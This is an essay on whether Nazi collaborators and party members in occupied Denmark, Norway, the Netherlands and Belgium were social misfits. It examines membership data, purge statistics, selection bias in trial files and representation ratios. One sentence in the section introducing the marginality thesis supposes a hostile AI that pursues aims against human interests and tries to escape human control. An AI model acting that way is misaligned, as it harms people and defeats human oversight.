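# Were Nazi collaborators social misfits? What membership registers and trial files show

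## The claim that collaborators were misfits, and how to test it

Between April and June 1940, Germany conquered Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium and France, and it held most of this territory until 1944 or 1945. Almost everyone who lived there had some dealings with the Germans. A collaborator is someone who went further than they had to, whatever the motive, and whose own country judged them disloyal for it after the war. The term includes both a mayor who helped round up Jews and a volunteer who fought in German uniform. A collaborationist is a collaborator who wanted a German victory or a Nazi order at home, typically a party member or an armed volunteer.

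The parties existed before the occupation. Anton Mussert, an engineer, founded the Nationaal-Socialistische Beweging (NSB) in the Netherlands in the early 1930s. It won 7 percent of the vote in the provincial elections of 1935 but fell to 4 percent two years later, according to Orlow's *A Difficult Relationship of Unequal Relatives* (1999), a history of the party's dealings with the German Nazis. In Norway, Vidkun Quisling led Nasjonal Samling (NS), which never won a seat in parliament. Denmark had the Danmarks Nationalsocialistiske Arbejderparti (DNSAP). In Belgium, the Flemish VNV and the mainly French-speaking Rex competed for German favour, and France had several rival parties.

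The collaborationist parties stayed small even with the German army's support. At their wartime peaks, in round numbers, the NSB had 100,000 members among 9 million Dutch people (a little over 1 percent), the NS had 45,000 among 3 million Norwegians (1.5 percent), and the DNSAP had 20,000 among nearly 4 million Danes (half a percent). The Belgian movements together were probably similar in size to the Dutch one, and the French parties drew a smaller share of the population. Leaving children out of the population raises all these percentages by about a third.

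After the liberation each country arrested, tried, dismissed or took rights away from suspected collaborators, in what is called the purge. De Haan's *Failures and mistakes* (2010), a history of how the Dutch have seen collaboration, gives figures for the Netherlands of 120,000 to 150,000 arrests, 165,000 investigations and about 400,000 personal files. Judges convicted 14,562 people of specific crimes, and lay tribunals convicted another 49,920 for failures of loyalty, such as membership of the NSB. De Haan also puts the number convicted and imprisoned at over 100,000, which is more than the sum of those two figures and may include people held in camps without a judgment. France convicted a similar number out of a much larger population, and Belgium's purge was roughly the size of the Dutch one. Norway made membership of the NS punishable in itself, but Denmark did not do the same for the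 DNSAP.

Many writers after 1945 held that the people who joined had been failures, outcasts or criminals. This view, the marginality thesis, holds that collaborationists came disproportionately from people who were poorly placed or poorly integrated in their society before they joined. The full-strength version adds that such people had less to lose. A man with a good job, a family and friends in the local choir risks a lot by joining an invader his neighbours hate, while a man with none of these risks little and gains a uniform, a wage and a chance to get even. If that is right, a clerk with the poor-relief rolls and the police register could have drawn up a fair list of likely recruits in 1939. The thesis might also help predict who would knowingly serve a hostile AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims against human interests and tries to escape human control. Nobody has records on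 that question yet.

The thesis that collaborators were misfits concerns the collaborationists, so it has to be tested on them. De Haan reports that the purge boards discharged or reprimanded about a third of the 726 Dutch burgomasters who stayed in office throughout the occupation. Burgomasters are by definition well placed, but these men don't refute the thesis, because most of them were officials who had bent to the occupier.

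### Where the idea came from

The idea was circulating before the war. In 1937 the Dutch critic Menno ter Braak wrote a pamphlet, *Het nationaal-socialisme als rancuneleer* ("National Socialism as a doctrine of rancour"), which opens with him asking a retired diplomat whether National Socialism was a real danger in the Netherlands. The diplomat replied that it was no danger at all, but a little troop of *ratés*, French for people who have failed in life.

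Ter Braak gets remembered for agreeing, and he did agree in one respect. He called Nazism a movement of *ratés* because resentment was what drove it. His explanation of the resentment, though, goes against the diplomat. A democratic culture tells everyone that they have an equal right to its goods. People in fact get very unequal amounts, and they feel the gap as an injustice whose cause they cannot find. So resentment is everywhere in such a society, and ter Braak found it in Rousseau and Marx too. He also thought that it knew no class. An election issue of the NSB's newspaper had printed pictures of a farm labourer's family and a count's family side by side, with a caption about the one ideal that joined them, and ter Braak remarked that what really joined them was resentment. On this theory one should expect Nazis in every layer of society. It comes close to the opposite of the marginality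 thesis, and whoever quotes only the line about *ratés* is quoting the diplomat. (Ter Braak was writing polemic and counted nobody.)

Social scientists soon made similar claims. The sociologist Hans Gerth wrote in 1940 that the Nazi following consisted of "unsuccessful" persons from every stratum of German society, a description that Rogowski (1977), in *The Gauleiter and the Social Origins of Fascism*, calls influential. Daniel Lerner's *The Nazi Elite* (1951), a study of the biographies of Nazi leaders, gave the idea its academic name, "marginal men". The term meant, roughly, people who departed from what was usual in German society, for instance in their origins or careers. Lerner's later magazine article, *The Role of Brains in the Total State*, describes the early Nazi leaders as would-be intellectuals who had not succeeded, with Hitler, whom an architectural school had rejected, as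 the model. Lerner's explanation is that many professional intellectuals were committed to the liberal government the Nazis were fighting, so the party had to make do with unsuccessful ones. After 1933 a different type, the plebeian administrator, took over.

Hannah Arendt's *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, also published in 1951, distinguishes leaders from followers, whereas the thesis treats them as one group. The leaders came from what she called the mob, the castoffs of all classes. These were déclassés, people who had fallen below the social position of their family or earlier career. The followers came from the masses, who were isolated because the classes and parties that had once given them a place had broken down. People who belonged to the masses in her sense could still have good jobs.

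In the Netherlands, the image of the collaborator as a failure came first from fiction and then from psychiatry. Theun de Vries's novella *W.A.-man*, which a resistance publisher brought out in 1944, is about a small grocer's son who has always failed at school and in life, and who stops feeling like a failure when he puts on the NSB uniform. After the war, the psychiatrist A.L.C. Palies told the foundation that supervised released collaborators that the occupation had been a perfect opportunity for psychopaths. De Haan and Romijn's *Nieuwe geschiedschrijving van de collaboratie* argues that this medical language made collaboration less disruptive for Dutch society by reducing it to individual case histories. De Haan adds that it also made it easier to take collaborators back. That the image was so useful is a good reason to be suspicious of it, but it isn't evidence that the image is false.

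Former members of the resistance had a different complaint. One of them, the criminologist Willem Nagel, writing as J.B. Charles in 1953, warned readers that the traitors were sitting opposite them on the train with the morning paper.

Loe de Jong and A.A. de Jonge then put the image into the standard histories. Damsma and Schumacher, who dispute it on the basis of local files, sum it up in *De strijd om Amsterdam* as "opportunistic" and "isolated". De Jonge had written in 1968 that the many members who joined after May 1940 may have included some muddle-headed idealists but were mainly job-hunters. But opportunism doesn't belong in the claim that collaborators were misfits, because a successful lawyer who wants to be a judge can be as much of a job-hunter as an unemployed clerk. Only "isolated" describes where members stood in society.

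### The rival view

The other side holds that members looked much like the people around them, and that researchers need to explain how ordinary people came to join. Its best figures so far also come from Germany, where Luis Bosshart, Max Deter, Leander Heldring, Cathrin Mohr and Matthias Weigand digitised the near-complete surviving membership records of the Nazi Party. The Berlin School of Economics summarises their question as whether members were mainly extremists or, in many cases, ordinary citizens. According to Harvard Gazette's *Who joined the Nazi Party* (2026), membership differed drastically between municipalities in the same county with similar populations and industries, and 40 percent of municipalities had no members at all. People who joined before 1933 seem to have been more committed, while later joiners were probably responding to social pressure and political change.

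The members do not look especially poor either. In *Rise and Fall in the Third Reich*, Blum and de Bromhead (2017) compared German soldiers' occupations with their fathers'. They found that members of Nazi organisations had moved up more than other men, and they attribute this to the kind of men who joined rather than to any reward for joining. A summary for general readers in The Conversation, also called *Rise and fall in the Third Reich*, puts the sample at about 10,000 men and reports that those from a higher-status background were almost twice as likely to join the party. *The Social Backgrounds of Nazi Leaders* (2022) covers more than 2,000 politicians, officials, academics and other prominent Germans. Nazi members of parliament ranged from industrial workers to aristocrats. The movement's backers outside parliament typically belonged to the educated middle class and resembled the highly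 educated members of the liberal and democratic parties. These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that the leaders were would-be intellectuals.

So the thesis looks doubtful for Germany, the country it was designed to explain, but it could still hold for collaborators. A German who joined the Nazi party in 1937 was joining the party of his own government, and his neighbours might well approve, whereas a Norwegian who joined the NS in 1942 was joining the party of an invader and could expect his neighbours to stop speaking to him. The thesis depends on this rejection, which is supposed to keep well-placed people out. The German findings make it less likely that Nazi ideas appealed only to failures, but they can't show who was willing to risk rejection in an occupied country.

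### Five claims in one word

"Marginal" has meant at least five things in this debate: poor or downwardly mobile, socially isolated, criminal, mentally abnormal, and belonging to a national or religious minority. These traits don't reliably occur together, so a study that finds one of them among collaborators hasn't shown any of the others. Orlow relates that Count de Marchant et d'Ansembourg, the NSB's leader in the southern province of Limburg, held both German and Dutch citizenship until 1935 and had fought on the German side in the First World War. His ties to Germany made him marginal as a Dutchman, though he ranked near the top of Dutch society.

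Worse, lumping the five traits together makes the thesis nearly impossible to refute. If each trait applies to 15 percent of the population and the traits are independent, then 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56 percent, of ordinary people have at least one. A historian who searches any party member's life for something out of the ordinary will usually find it, but would usually find it in the lives of people who never joined as well.

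Even the economic claim combines two claims, that collaborators were poor and that they had come down in the world. Researchers can judge poverty from a person's own occupation, income or tax record. To identify a fall, they have to compare that occupation with the father's, or with what the person's schooling should have led to. Rogowski, who studied the Gauleiter, the Nazi Party's regional bosses, used schooling. He distinguished four levels of education and five of occupation, worked out which occupation each education normally led to in early twentieth-century Germany, and treated a man who ended up lower as having fallen. He also asked how many other Germans had fallen by the same rule, a step many writers on the subject have skipped. Using a West German survey of 1959, he got about 15 percent for the generation that started work before the First World War and about 12 percent for the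 one that started in the 1920s. These figures rest on small samples, 13 people out of 88 and 11 out of 90, all with more than basic schooling. Still, they are enough to show that a party in which one educated member in seven had fallen need not have drawn disproportionately on such people.

Without such a baseline, a percentage can mislead even a careful reader. Peter Merkl reexamined several hundred life stories that early Nazis had written in the 1930s and found that at least 40 percent of the writers had suffered serious economic disruption between 1914 and 1933. He also found that 15.9 percent of them had been out of work at some time between 1928 and 1933, which Rogowski calls rather high. But in early 1932 Germany had more than six million registered unemployed, close to a fifth of the workforce at a single moment. By comparison, 15.9 percent over five years looks ordinary or even low,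 though that depends on how many of the writers were wage earners.

Testing whether collaborators were isolated requires other evidence, such as marriages, club memberships and the testimony of neighbours. For Germany, *Bowling for Fascism* compared towns by how many civic associations they had, from choirs to animal breeders' clubs. Where the density of associations was one standard deviation higher, people joined the Nazi Party at least a third faster. According to a University of Oregon teaching page, new members were also over-represented in places with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants, where one would expect the fewest isolated people. Both results count against the idea that the party drew on lonely people, but neither is conclusive because they describe places rather than individuals. The loners in a sociable town might have been the ones who joined. For the Low Countries, there is evidence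 about individuals. De Haan and Romijn describe Helen Grevers's research on the many letters that people wrote to the courts on behalf of collaborators they knew. Some of the writers flatly rejected National Socialism. The letters suggest that these collaborators had not dropped out of society, but those for whom nobody wrote are missing from this evidence.

A criminal record seems the easiest of the five to check, because the state kept the register, but it is again hard to choose whom to compare collaborators with. Convictions are more common among men than women and in some classes than others, and a man of forty has had more time to acquire one than a man of twenty. The kind of offence also matters. A conviction for theft in 1932 fits the claim that collaborators were misfits, whereas a fine for brawling at a party march in 1936 results from party membership.

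Psychiatrists who found mentally disturbed people among imprisoned collaborators could not say whether such people were more common there than in the general population, because nobody had examined the collaborators' neighbours. It is also easy to go from saying that some collaborators were disturbed to saying that most were. Palies asked only that the foundation consider that some people might have joined the NSB because of mental disturbance, which is surely true of any organisation with 100,000 members.

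Minority membership differs from the others because it needn't involve any failure or misfortune. The German-speaking minority in southern Denmark had its own Nazi party, and a farmer who joined it could be doing what his relatives and his pastor expected of him. De Haan and Romijn point out that in Flanders the choice often went back to the previous generation, in families whom the state had already accused of anti-national activity in the First World War. These people were marginal to the Danish or Belgian nation but might be central to their own community. If they turn out to be over-represented, the likely explanation is a competing loyalty, which has little to do with being a misfit.

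### Before joining, not after

For all five, only marginality that came before joining counts. Many consequences of joining look just like the causes that the thesis proposes. From the end of 1933 the Dutch government barred its civil servants from the NSB, so a man could lose his post for his membership and appear in a later file as a dismissed clerk with a grudge. During the occupation, neighbours snubbed NSB families in the street. After it, members faced internment and the loss of jobs, property and civil rights. An investigator who met such a man in 1946 would find him unemployed, friendless and quite possibly depressed, but could not tell from this how he had lived in 1939. De Jong's and De Jonge's description of the member as "isolated" has the same weakness, because the standard picture shows him during the occupation, when he was already losing friends because of his membership.

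The opposite error is also possible. The Germans gave party members positions they would never have got in peacetime, including that of mayor in many Dutch towns, so a 1943 list of members' occupations will show a more successful group than the one that signed up. The safe method is to use facts fixed before members joined, such as their father's occupation, schooling, prewar address or tax assessment, and dated convictions.

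### Over-represented compared with whom?

Most of the studies are based on the representation ratio, which is a category's share of the members divided by its share of the comparable population. A ratio of 1 means the category is proportionally represented. In an invented example, 12 percent of the men in a party were unemployed in the year before they joined, compared with 8 percent of all men of the same age in the same region that year. The ratio is 12 / 8 = 1.5.

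The ratio also measures how much likelier than average an unemployed man was to join. If 2 percent of all these men joined the party, then 3 percent of the unemployed ones did (1.5 × 2). That is a real difference, and it may help explain why people joined. But 97 percent of the unemployed men stayed out, and 88 percent of the members had a job. A group can be clearly over-represented in a movement and still be a minority of its members.

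Sample size also matters. If 12 percent of a sample of 100 members were unemployed, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 6 to 18 percent, and the ratio anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, which is too wide a range to show that the unemployed were over-represented. With 1,000 members, the ratio's range narrows to roughly 1.25 to 1.75, and we can safely conclude that the unemployed were over-represented.

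The words "comparable population" do most of the work in the definition, and age shows why. Young men earn less than older men, own less and are less often married. If a party recruits mainly young men, its members will look poor and unattached next to the whole male population even when each of them is exactly as well off as others of his age. Here is a second invented example, in which members and non-members of the same age are equally likely to have a low income:

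| | Aged 18–29 | Aged 30 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all men | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| Share of party members | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Low income, all men | 40% | 16% | 22% |
| Low income, party members | 40% | 16% | 30.4% |
| Representation ratio | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.38 |

The ratio of 1.38 in the last column arises entirely because the party's members were young. If their rate of low income were a tenth lower in both age groups, at 36 and 14.4 percent, they would be somewhat better off than others their age, but the overall ratio would still be 1.24. Someone who had only the totals would then wrongly conclude that members were poorer than their contemporaries.

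Region can distort a ratio in the same way. Orlow notes that the NSB had little success in the countryside, at a time when agriculture still employed about a fifth of the Dutch workforce. Farmers and farmhands will therefore seem underrepresented among its members when compared with the national population, whatever sort of people joined. The remedy for both distortions is to compare members with others of the same sex, age and district. Matching them by occupation or income as well would be a mistake when studying poverty, because comparing poor members with equally poor neighbours cannot show whether the party attracted the poor.

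## How people got into the files, and who is missing

A fair comparison needs collaborators who are typical of collaborators, as well as the right neighbours to compare them with. Nobody has a random sample of collaborators, so historians rely on files. A person got a file only if the law covered what he had done, someone reported or listed him, the police found him alive, and a prosecutor thought the case worth pursuing. Some people dropped out at each stage. If those who dropped out were richer or had more friends than the rest, the people left in the archive will look poorer or lonelier than collaborators as a whole. This selection bias can be large enough to make an ordinary group look marginal.

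### What the law made an offence

*Citizen Outcasts* (Seemann 2019) traces one penalty, the loss of civil rights, through the decrees the Norwegian government issued from London during the occupation. The first, of October 1941, let courts strip traitors of their civil rights for life. The Quisling Decree of 22 January 1942 made membership of the NS a crime with a mandatory penalty, the loss of "public trust", which meant losing the right to vote, serve in the armed forces, practise a licensed trade and run a company. In December 1944 the government adopted, almost unchanged, a draft by the resistance's lawyers that also let courts bar people from owning land, ships or shares.

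The penalty of fines and lost rights was meant to let the state punish everyone who had joined the party at almost no cost. Ministers knew that tens of thousands of people had joined, while the prewar courts had handled 5,000 to 6,000 criminal cases a year and the prisons had little room. The planners expected about 30,000 prosecutions. Seemann reports that the authorities eventually investigated 3.2 percent of the population and the courts sentenced 46,085 people, about 18,000 of them to prison.

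The decrees applied to anyone who had joined the NS, or stayed in it, after the German invasion of 9 April 1940, even if they had done nothing for the party. *Intended Pariahs* (Vaale and Borge, 2024) reports that some 30,000 of these passive members stood trial. The Penal Code of 1902 required courts to examine carefully what a defendant had intended, and nobody had settled whether the decrees overrode it. Judges differed considerably in how they assessed guilt, but in most cases they dealt with intent summarily. The Norwegian files are therefore probably better evidence of who joined than of why, since prosecutors who only had to prove membership had little need to ask about reasons.

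The 46,085 sentences are very close to the NS's peak membership of 45,000. This is partly coincidence, since some of the people sentenced had never been members, and more people must have belonged to the party over the years than at its peak. Still, a Norwegian who joined and survived the war was likely to end up with a file, whether he was a minister or a retired postman, so the Norwegian files come close to a full count of the party.

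Denmark's parliament passed a retroactive law on collaboration on 31 May 1945. It punished German military service, service in a corps that worked with the occupier against Danish citizens, police work for the Germans, and informing. Membership alone in the DNSAP, the Danish Nazi party, or a similar organisation was not an offence, but the law did punish top leaders who had assisted their party's cooperation with the Germans or failed to oppose it.

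Det Statistiske Departement, the Danish statistical office, published the official count in *Retsopgøret med landssvigerne* (1958). It covers everyone the courts finally convicted, 12,877 men and 644 women. Only about 1,600 of them broke the section that contained the leadership clause, and that section also covered offences such as editing a pro-German newspaper and guarding prisoners for the German police. The DNSAP had 20,000 members. Some who did not break this section entered the files for other reasons, such as volunteering for the front, but the courts had no legal reason to look at the rest.

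A widowed dairy farmer of 55 who joined her country's Nazi party in 1940, paid her dues and did nothing else would have a file in Norway but not in Denmark. If she had a nephew in the Waffen-SS, the armed branch of the SS, he would probably have a file in Denmark. The Danish files will therefore contain more young men and fewer women than the Norwegian ones, even if the two parties attracted exactly the same people. Young men look poor and unattached compared with the whole population, so if Danish convicts turn out to be more marginal than Norwegian ones, the first explanation to consider is the difference in the law.

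Legal categories can also mislead within one country, because they can group very different kinds of service. Det Statistiske Departement lists 6,930 men whom the courts convicted only of German war service. This row of the table combines volunteers who spent years on the eastern front with guards of various kinds and the Zeitfreiwillige, a part-time corps of the German minority in southern Jutland that drilled in case the Allies landed. The corps explains much of why men born in southern Jutland made up 26 percent of the convicted men but only 4.9 percent of all Danish men.

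### The Dutch investigations

The Dutch approach fell between these two. The government in London also prepared the purge by decree. Special courts tried crimes, such as betraying people to the Germans or fighting for them. Tribunals, each made up of a lawyer as chair and two lay members, dealt with disloyal conduct, including NSB membership. They could intern people, confiscate their property and take away their rights.

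Before a case reached either body, a political investigation service collected accusations, questioned suspects and witnesses, and passed the results to a prosecutor. The prosecutor could send the case to a court or a tribunal, drop it, or release the suspect on conditions without trial. The papers from all these stages are now in the Centraal Archief Bijzondere Rechtspleging (CABR), whose index of names went online in 2025.

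Dutch files were usually opened on suspicion, whereas the Danish official count includes only people who were convicted. By de Haan's figures, the special courts and tribunals convicted 64,482 people, and there are about 400,000 personal files, or roughly one conviction for every six files. One person can have several files, so the share of people convicted was higher. The archive therefore includes many collaborators whom prosecutors let go, and historians can compare them with those who went to trial.

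The files also include people who had done little or nothing. A business rival or a neighbour with a grievance could start an investigation. Including these people tends to make collaborators look more like the general population than they were. Suppose that the true representation ratio of the unemployed among collaborators was 1.5, and that a quarter of the files concern innocent people of average social position. The ratio in the files will be 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 1, or about 1.4. Restricting the study to convictions removes most of the innocent people, but prosecutors' choices about whom to try then affect the results again.

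### From the arrest list to the courtroom

The Danish resistance had prepared for the arrests. Its central card index held 40,000 names at the liberation, and armed men went from door to door with lists filled in beforehand (Klüwer 2015, *Fra Fronten til Fængslet*). Even if every later convict had been on those lists, the courts would have convicted only about a third of the people named. Such lists were more likely to include people whose collaboration was easy to see. A man who came home on leave in German uniform was easier to notice than one who did business with the Germans. The public may also have been more likely to report people whom nobody in the neighbourhood wanted to protect. If so, the files exaggerate how isolated collaborators were, but we don't know by how much.

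German recruiters had already screened the volunteers years earlier. Klüwer estimates that about 12,000 Danes applied to the Waffen-SS, which accepted roughly half. It officially barred men with criminal records, though many got in anyway, and recruiters encouraged some of the men they rejected to try the navy, which had looser rules. The men who served were therefore probably more law-abiding than all those who had wanted to serve, so a low crime rate among SS volunteers is weak evidence against the marginality thesis.

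Volunteers who died in the war are also missing from the trial files. Well over 6,000 Danes served on the German side, and Klüwer estimates that the courts passed judgment on about 3,000 of them. Deaths at the front must explain part of the gap. Younger volunteers were more often in the line, while older ones often had supply or office jobs, so the group that courts saw in 1946 was older, and perhaps more settled, than the one that had enlisted. Those who joined early also faced the risk of being killed for longer than those who joined in 1944, so the survivors may include too few of the early enthusiasts.

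Others fled, and money, languages and foreign contacts made that easier. Léon Degrelle, the leader of Rex, escaped to Spain by plane in May 1945. A Belgian court had already sentenced him to death in his absence, so he has a file, but nobody could question him for it. Where escape was easier for the well connected, the files include too few people from the top of the movement, which makes its members look humbler than they were.

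Trial files also leave out people who were too young to prosecute. Danish courts tried volunteers who had enlisted at 16 or 17, but not a boy who had marched with a party's youth wing at 13. Children like him had often followed their parents, so the files miss some people who came to the movement through a stable family rather than through any personal failure.

Officials and businessmen are missing for a different reason, since much of their purge took place outside the courts. The Danish law had a section for civil servants who had given the Germans help beyond their instructions. Det Statistiske Departement found one man convicted with this as his main offence and two with it as a lesser one. But Borge and Vaale explain in *Unfaithful servants?* that Denmark and Norway also purged "unnational" officials through administrative proceedings, with very different outcomes. The papers on an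 official who lost his post that way stayed with his employer or a ministry, so a study of court records won't find him.

In August 1945 Denmark passed a second law, for businessmen, with a maximum sentence of four years in prison. Parliament meant it only for the more serious cases. The courts convicted 1,114 men under this law alone. A third of them had spent no time in detention before trial, compared with 1.5 percent of the men convicted only of war service. A study of internment camps will therefore miss many of the richest collaborators. This matters less for the marginality thesis than one might expect, because a contractor who built airfields for profit was a collaborator but not necessarily a collaborationist. The distortion is serious only where the missing officials and businessmen were also party members.

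The order in which the Danish courts heard cases can also distort a sample, because the first year of judgments includes many ordinary soldiers and hardly any company directors. The law required the police to detain most suspects until judgment, so the courts tried to finish minor cases before suspects had been held longer than their likely sentences. By the middle of 1946, they had dealt with 72 percent of the men accused only of war service, 26 percent of those accused of both police work for the Germans and other offences, and 11 percent of those accused only of economic collaboration.

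### What decided a sentence in Denmark

Klüwer wanted to know whether Danish judges had given in to public anger. He took 700 lower-court cases of men who had been in German military service and recorded about two dozen facts about each, including age, occupation, earlier convictions, national allegiance, branch of service, stated motive and date of judgment. He then tested which of these went with longer or shorter sentences.

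The sample contains 361 men who had served in the Waffen-SS and 366 who had served in the German army, air force or navy, including 27 who had served in both groups. Only about a tenth of the volunteers were in the regular forces, so the sample is suited to comparing the services but doesn't represent the volunteers as a whole. This may be one reason why 19 percent of the men in the sample had earlier convictions, while the sociologist Karl O. Christiansen found 14.2 percent among all those punished for German military service.

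The date of judgment had a large effect on sentence length. The 23 sentences of July 1945 averaged 42.8 months, close to the four-year minimum that the law then prescribed. The average was 44.4 months in September and fell to 27.3 in October. Judges were therefore giving shorter sentences well before parliament softened the law in June 1946. The early cases were not the most serious ones, since the courts generally tried privates and guards first.

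The table below gives some of Klüwer's other comparisons. Where the interval in the last column includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference.

| Groups compared | Average sentences, months | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Served partly in Denmark / only abroad | 32.0 / 21.9 | 6.5 to 13.7 |
| Danish-minded / German minority | 25.6 / 18.4 | 5.1 to 9.2 |
| Earlier convictions / none | 27.1 / 22.7 | 1.0 to 7.8 |
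| Enlisted after / before 29 August 1943 | 25.3 / 22.8 | −0.02 to 5.2 |
| Unskilled / skilled workers | 21 / 20 | −1.7 to 3.7 |

Courts were much more lenient with defendants who had enlisted young. Those who had joined at 16 or 17 received sentences averaging 12.2 months, compared with 26.4 months for those who had joined in their twenties. Waffen-SS men received slightly longer sentences than the rest. Sentences did not differ significantly between foreign fronts, or between combat and support units, and the courts hardly looked into what volunteers had done to civilians in Croatia or Warsaw. Serving in Denmark counted heavily against defendants, partly because there were witnesses.

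Klüwer compared these factors one at a time, which doesn't separate the effects of factors that overlap. Men who said they had enlisted out of duty to their fatherland got fairly short sentences, 20.2 months on average, but 68 of these 73 men belonged to the German minority, whom the courts treated more mildly anyway. Some groups are also too small to support a conclusion. The nine professional officers and NCOs, for example, averaged 30 months, which fits the judges' view that such men should have known better.

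The most useful result for the marginality thesis is that skilled and unskilled workers got practically the same sentences. Danish courts therefore do not seem to have been harder on men of lower social status, at least at sentencing. The sample includes only men whose cases had reached judgment, so it can't show whether police and prosecutors were more likely to pursue a labourer than a clerk.

A study of prisoners rather than convicts will overrepresent men with long sentences, because they stay in prison longer. Men with earlier convictions make up 19 percent of Klüwer's cases, but if a prison took in the same mix of volunteers every month and kept each for his full term, they would make up about 22 percent of the prisoners on any given day. The German minority's share would fall from 28 percent to about 22. In practice, the distortion grew with time, because most of the trials took place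 within about two years, and by 1948 the men with short sentences had gone home.

### What is left on paper

The records that survive are often summaries. The Danish director of public prosecutions received a transcript of each judgment, with two to five pages on the case, the defendant's background and his explanation, and Klüwer worked from these. Det Statistiske Departement had only the cards on which the authorities registered sentences and releases, and complained that they gave few personal details. The occupation is missing for 21.6 percent of the men and 30.4 percent of the women. The cards don't show whether clerks tended to leave the space blank for people without steady work. If they did, the figures make the convicts look more steadily employed than they were.

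German records are less complete. Enough recruitment papers survived to prove who had joined the Waffen-SS, but camp staff destroyed most of the documents that might have incriminated guards. The usual estimate of about 100 Danish concentration camp guards is based on those who admitted serving, and the historian Dennis Larsen, whom Klüwer cites, thinks the true number was considerably higher.

The courts often had only a volunteer's own word for what he had done and why he had joined. Most men said they had driven lorries, carried supplies or fetched the wounded. Many said a recruiter had got them drunk in a bar and put a form in front of them. Others, who had been working in Germany, claimed they had had to choose between the army and a concentration camp. Judges could rarely disprove this, but there is no documentary evidence that the Germans systematically conscripted Danish workers in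 this way.

The incentives are clearest in what the men told the courts about politics. Most of the convinced Nazis stressed their hatred of communism rather than their support for Hitler. Klüwer calls this a wise choice, since sentences averaged 33.4 months for declared Nazis and 26.5 for declared anti-communists. However, there were too few declared Nazis for the difference to be statistically significant.

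Hardship could also help a defendant. One court gave a man 12 months after concluding that he had enlisted only because he was unemployed. Another counted it in a man's favour that a conviction in 1943 had cost him steady work in his trade. A third took into account that a 17-year-old who joined the navy late in 1944 had had a bad upbringing and was depressed after being sent away from home. Defendants in 1945 had no way of knowing it, but pleading poverty doesn't seem to have worked across the whole sample. Those who gave economic reasons averaged 23.9 months, about one month more than the general average.

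So defendants had reason to play down their political beliefs and emphasise bad luck, which made committed volunteers look more like drifters. A table of motives based on such statements will be biased towards the marginality thesis, whether or not the thesis is true. It will also oversimplify, because the transcripts usually give a single decisive reason although defendants had several motives.

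The statements still have some value as evidence. A few men told the court that they were still Nazis, and they can probably be believed because the admission damaged them. A claim to have grown up in a children's home or to have just got divorced is better evidence than a claim to have felt desperate, because there should be other records to check it against. Klüwer uses the statements to show what the judges had in front of them. They can't show how many volunteers joined from belief and how many from need.

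### Correcting for who was prosecuted

In principle, arithmetic can undo selection bias. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 collaborators, or 20 percent, were unskilled workers, and that the authorities prosecuted unskilled collaborators with probability 0.6 and others with probability 0.3. There would then be 200 × 0.6 = 120 files on unskilled workers and 800 × 0.3 = 240 on others, so unskilled workers would account for 33 percent of the 360 files. If they were also 20 percent of the comparable population, their true representation ratio would be 1, but the ratio in the files would be 1.67, making a movement with an ordinary share of unskilled workers look disproportionately poor.

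Dividing the number of files in each group by that group's probability of prosecution corrects this. The 120 files on unskilled workers represent 120 / 0.6 = 200 people, and the other 240 files represent 240 / 0.3 = 800, so the corrected share of unskilled workers is 20 percent. Only the ratio of the two probabilities affects the share of files on unskilled workers. If the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1, there would be far fewer files, but a third of them would still be on unskilled workers.

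Hardly anyone knows how likely different kinds of collaborators were to end up in the files. For the Danish volunteers, we can estimate only an overall figure. There are some 3,000 judgments for well over 6,000 men, so somewhat less than half ended up in the files. Separate figures for skilled and unskilled men would require the occupations of all the volunteers, including those who died in Russia or never came home. Court records can't supply these. They would have to come from a list in some other source, such as the movement's own paperwork, and where such a list exists, researchers might as well study it directly.

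A historian without one can still ask how much the answer depends on the unknown. Here is what a 33 percent share of the files could mean:

| How many times likelier prosecutors were to charge an unskilled collaborator | True share of unskilled workers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 25% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 14% |

A factor of 2 could come from small biases at several steps rather than from one prejudiced prosecutor, because the biases multiply. If an unskilled man was 1.2 times as likely as others to get through each of four steps (being reported, found, charged and convicted), the combined factor is 1.2⁴, or about 2.1. A bias of 1.2 at any single step would be very hard to notice.

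The method divides by each person's probability of entering the files, so it works only if that probability is above zero. A Norwegian study can correct for passive NS members being somewhat less likely than active ones to reach court, if it can estimate how much less likely they were. In Denmark, DNSAP members who only paid their dues could not be convicted for membership alone, so weighting the people in the files cannot correct for their absence.

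## National court statistics from Denmark, Norway and Belgium

Det Statistiske Departement tabulated all convicted Danish collaborators, 12,877 men and 644 women, counting each person once, so the figures describe the whole group rather than a sample. The office compared their birthplaces with the 1940 census, but for age, occupation and earlier convictions it used people sentenced for ordinary crimes in 1946. Collaborators could look respectable in that comparison and still have been badly off compared with their neighbours.

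### Young men and South Jutlanders

Men convicted of collaboration were more likely than ordinary male convicts to be under 21 (22.6 percent against 14.2) or 40 or over (21.1 percent against 18.5). However, the office recorded collaborators' ages at their first offence and ordinary convicts' ages at judgment. Using age at judgment for both groups would have shown fewer collaborators under 21 and even more aged 40 or over.

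Birthplace is the only trait with a proper baseline. The last column leaves out South Jutland because its very large share pushes the others down.

| Birthplace | Convicted men | All men, 1940 | Representation ratio | Ratio without South Jutland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 22.5% | 17.6% | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| South Jutland | 26.0% | 4.9% | 5.3 | – |
| Rest of Denmark | 46.1% | 75.7% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
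| Abroad | 5.4% | 1.8% | 3.0 | 3.9 |

South Jutland belonged to Germany until 1920 and was home to the German minority. Most people born there were not part of the minority, so if most of the region's convicts belonged to it, the minority's own ratio was well above 5.

Much of this comes from the Zeitfreiwillige, the minority's part-time corps. According to Det Statistiske Departement, most South Jutlanders convicted of war service had done no more than belong to it. The dates of their first offences fit this explanation. The corps was founded in January 1943. Among men born in South Jutland who were later convicted of war service alone, the average number committing their first offence rose from 41 a month in 1942 to 122 a month between January and late August 1943, then fell to 18 a month that autumn.

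Members of the Zeitfreiwillige kept their jobs and slept at home, so they hardly needed to be people with little to lose. But for some, membership led to something more serious. In February 1944 the German minority got a second corps, the Selbstschutz, which worked as a kind of police and recruited almost entirely from the Zeitfreiwillige. Of the 201 South Jutlanders convicted only of serving in such corps, 109 had committed their first offence in 1943.

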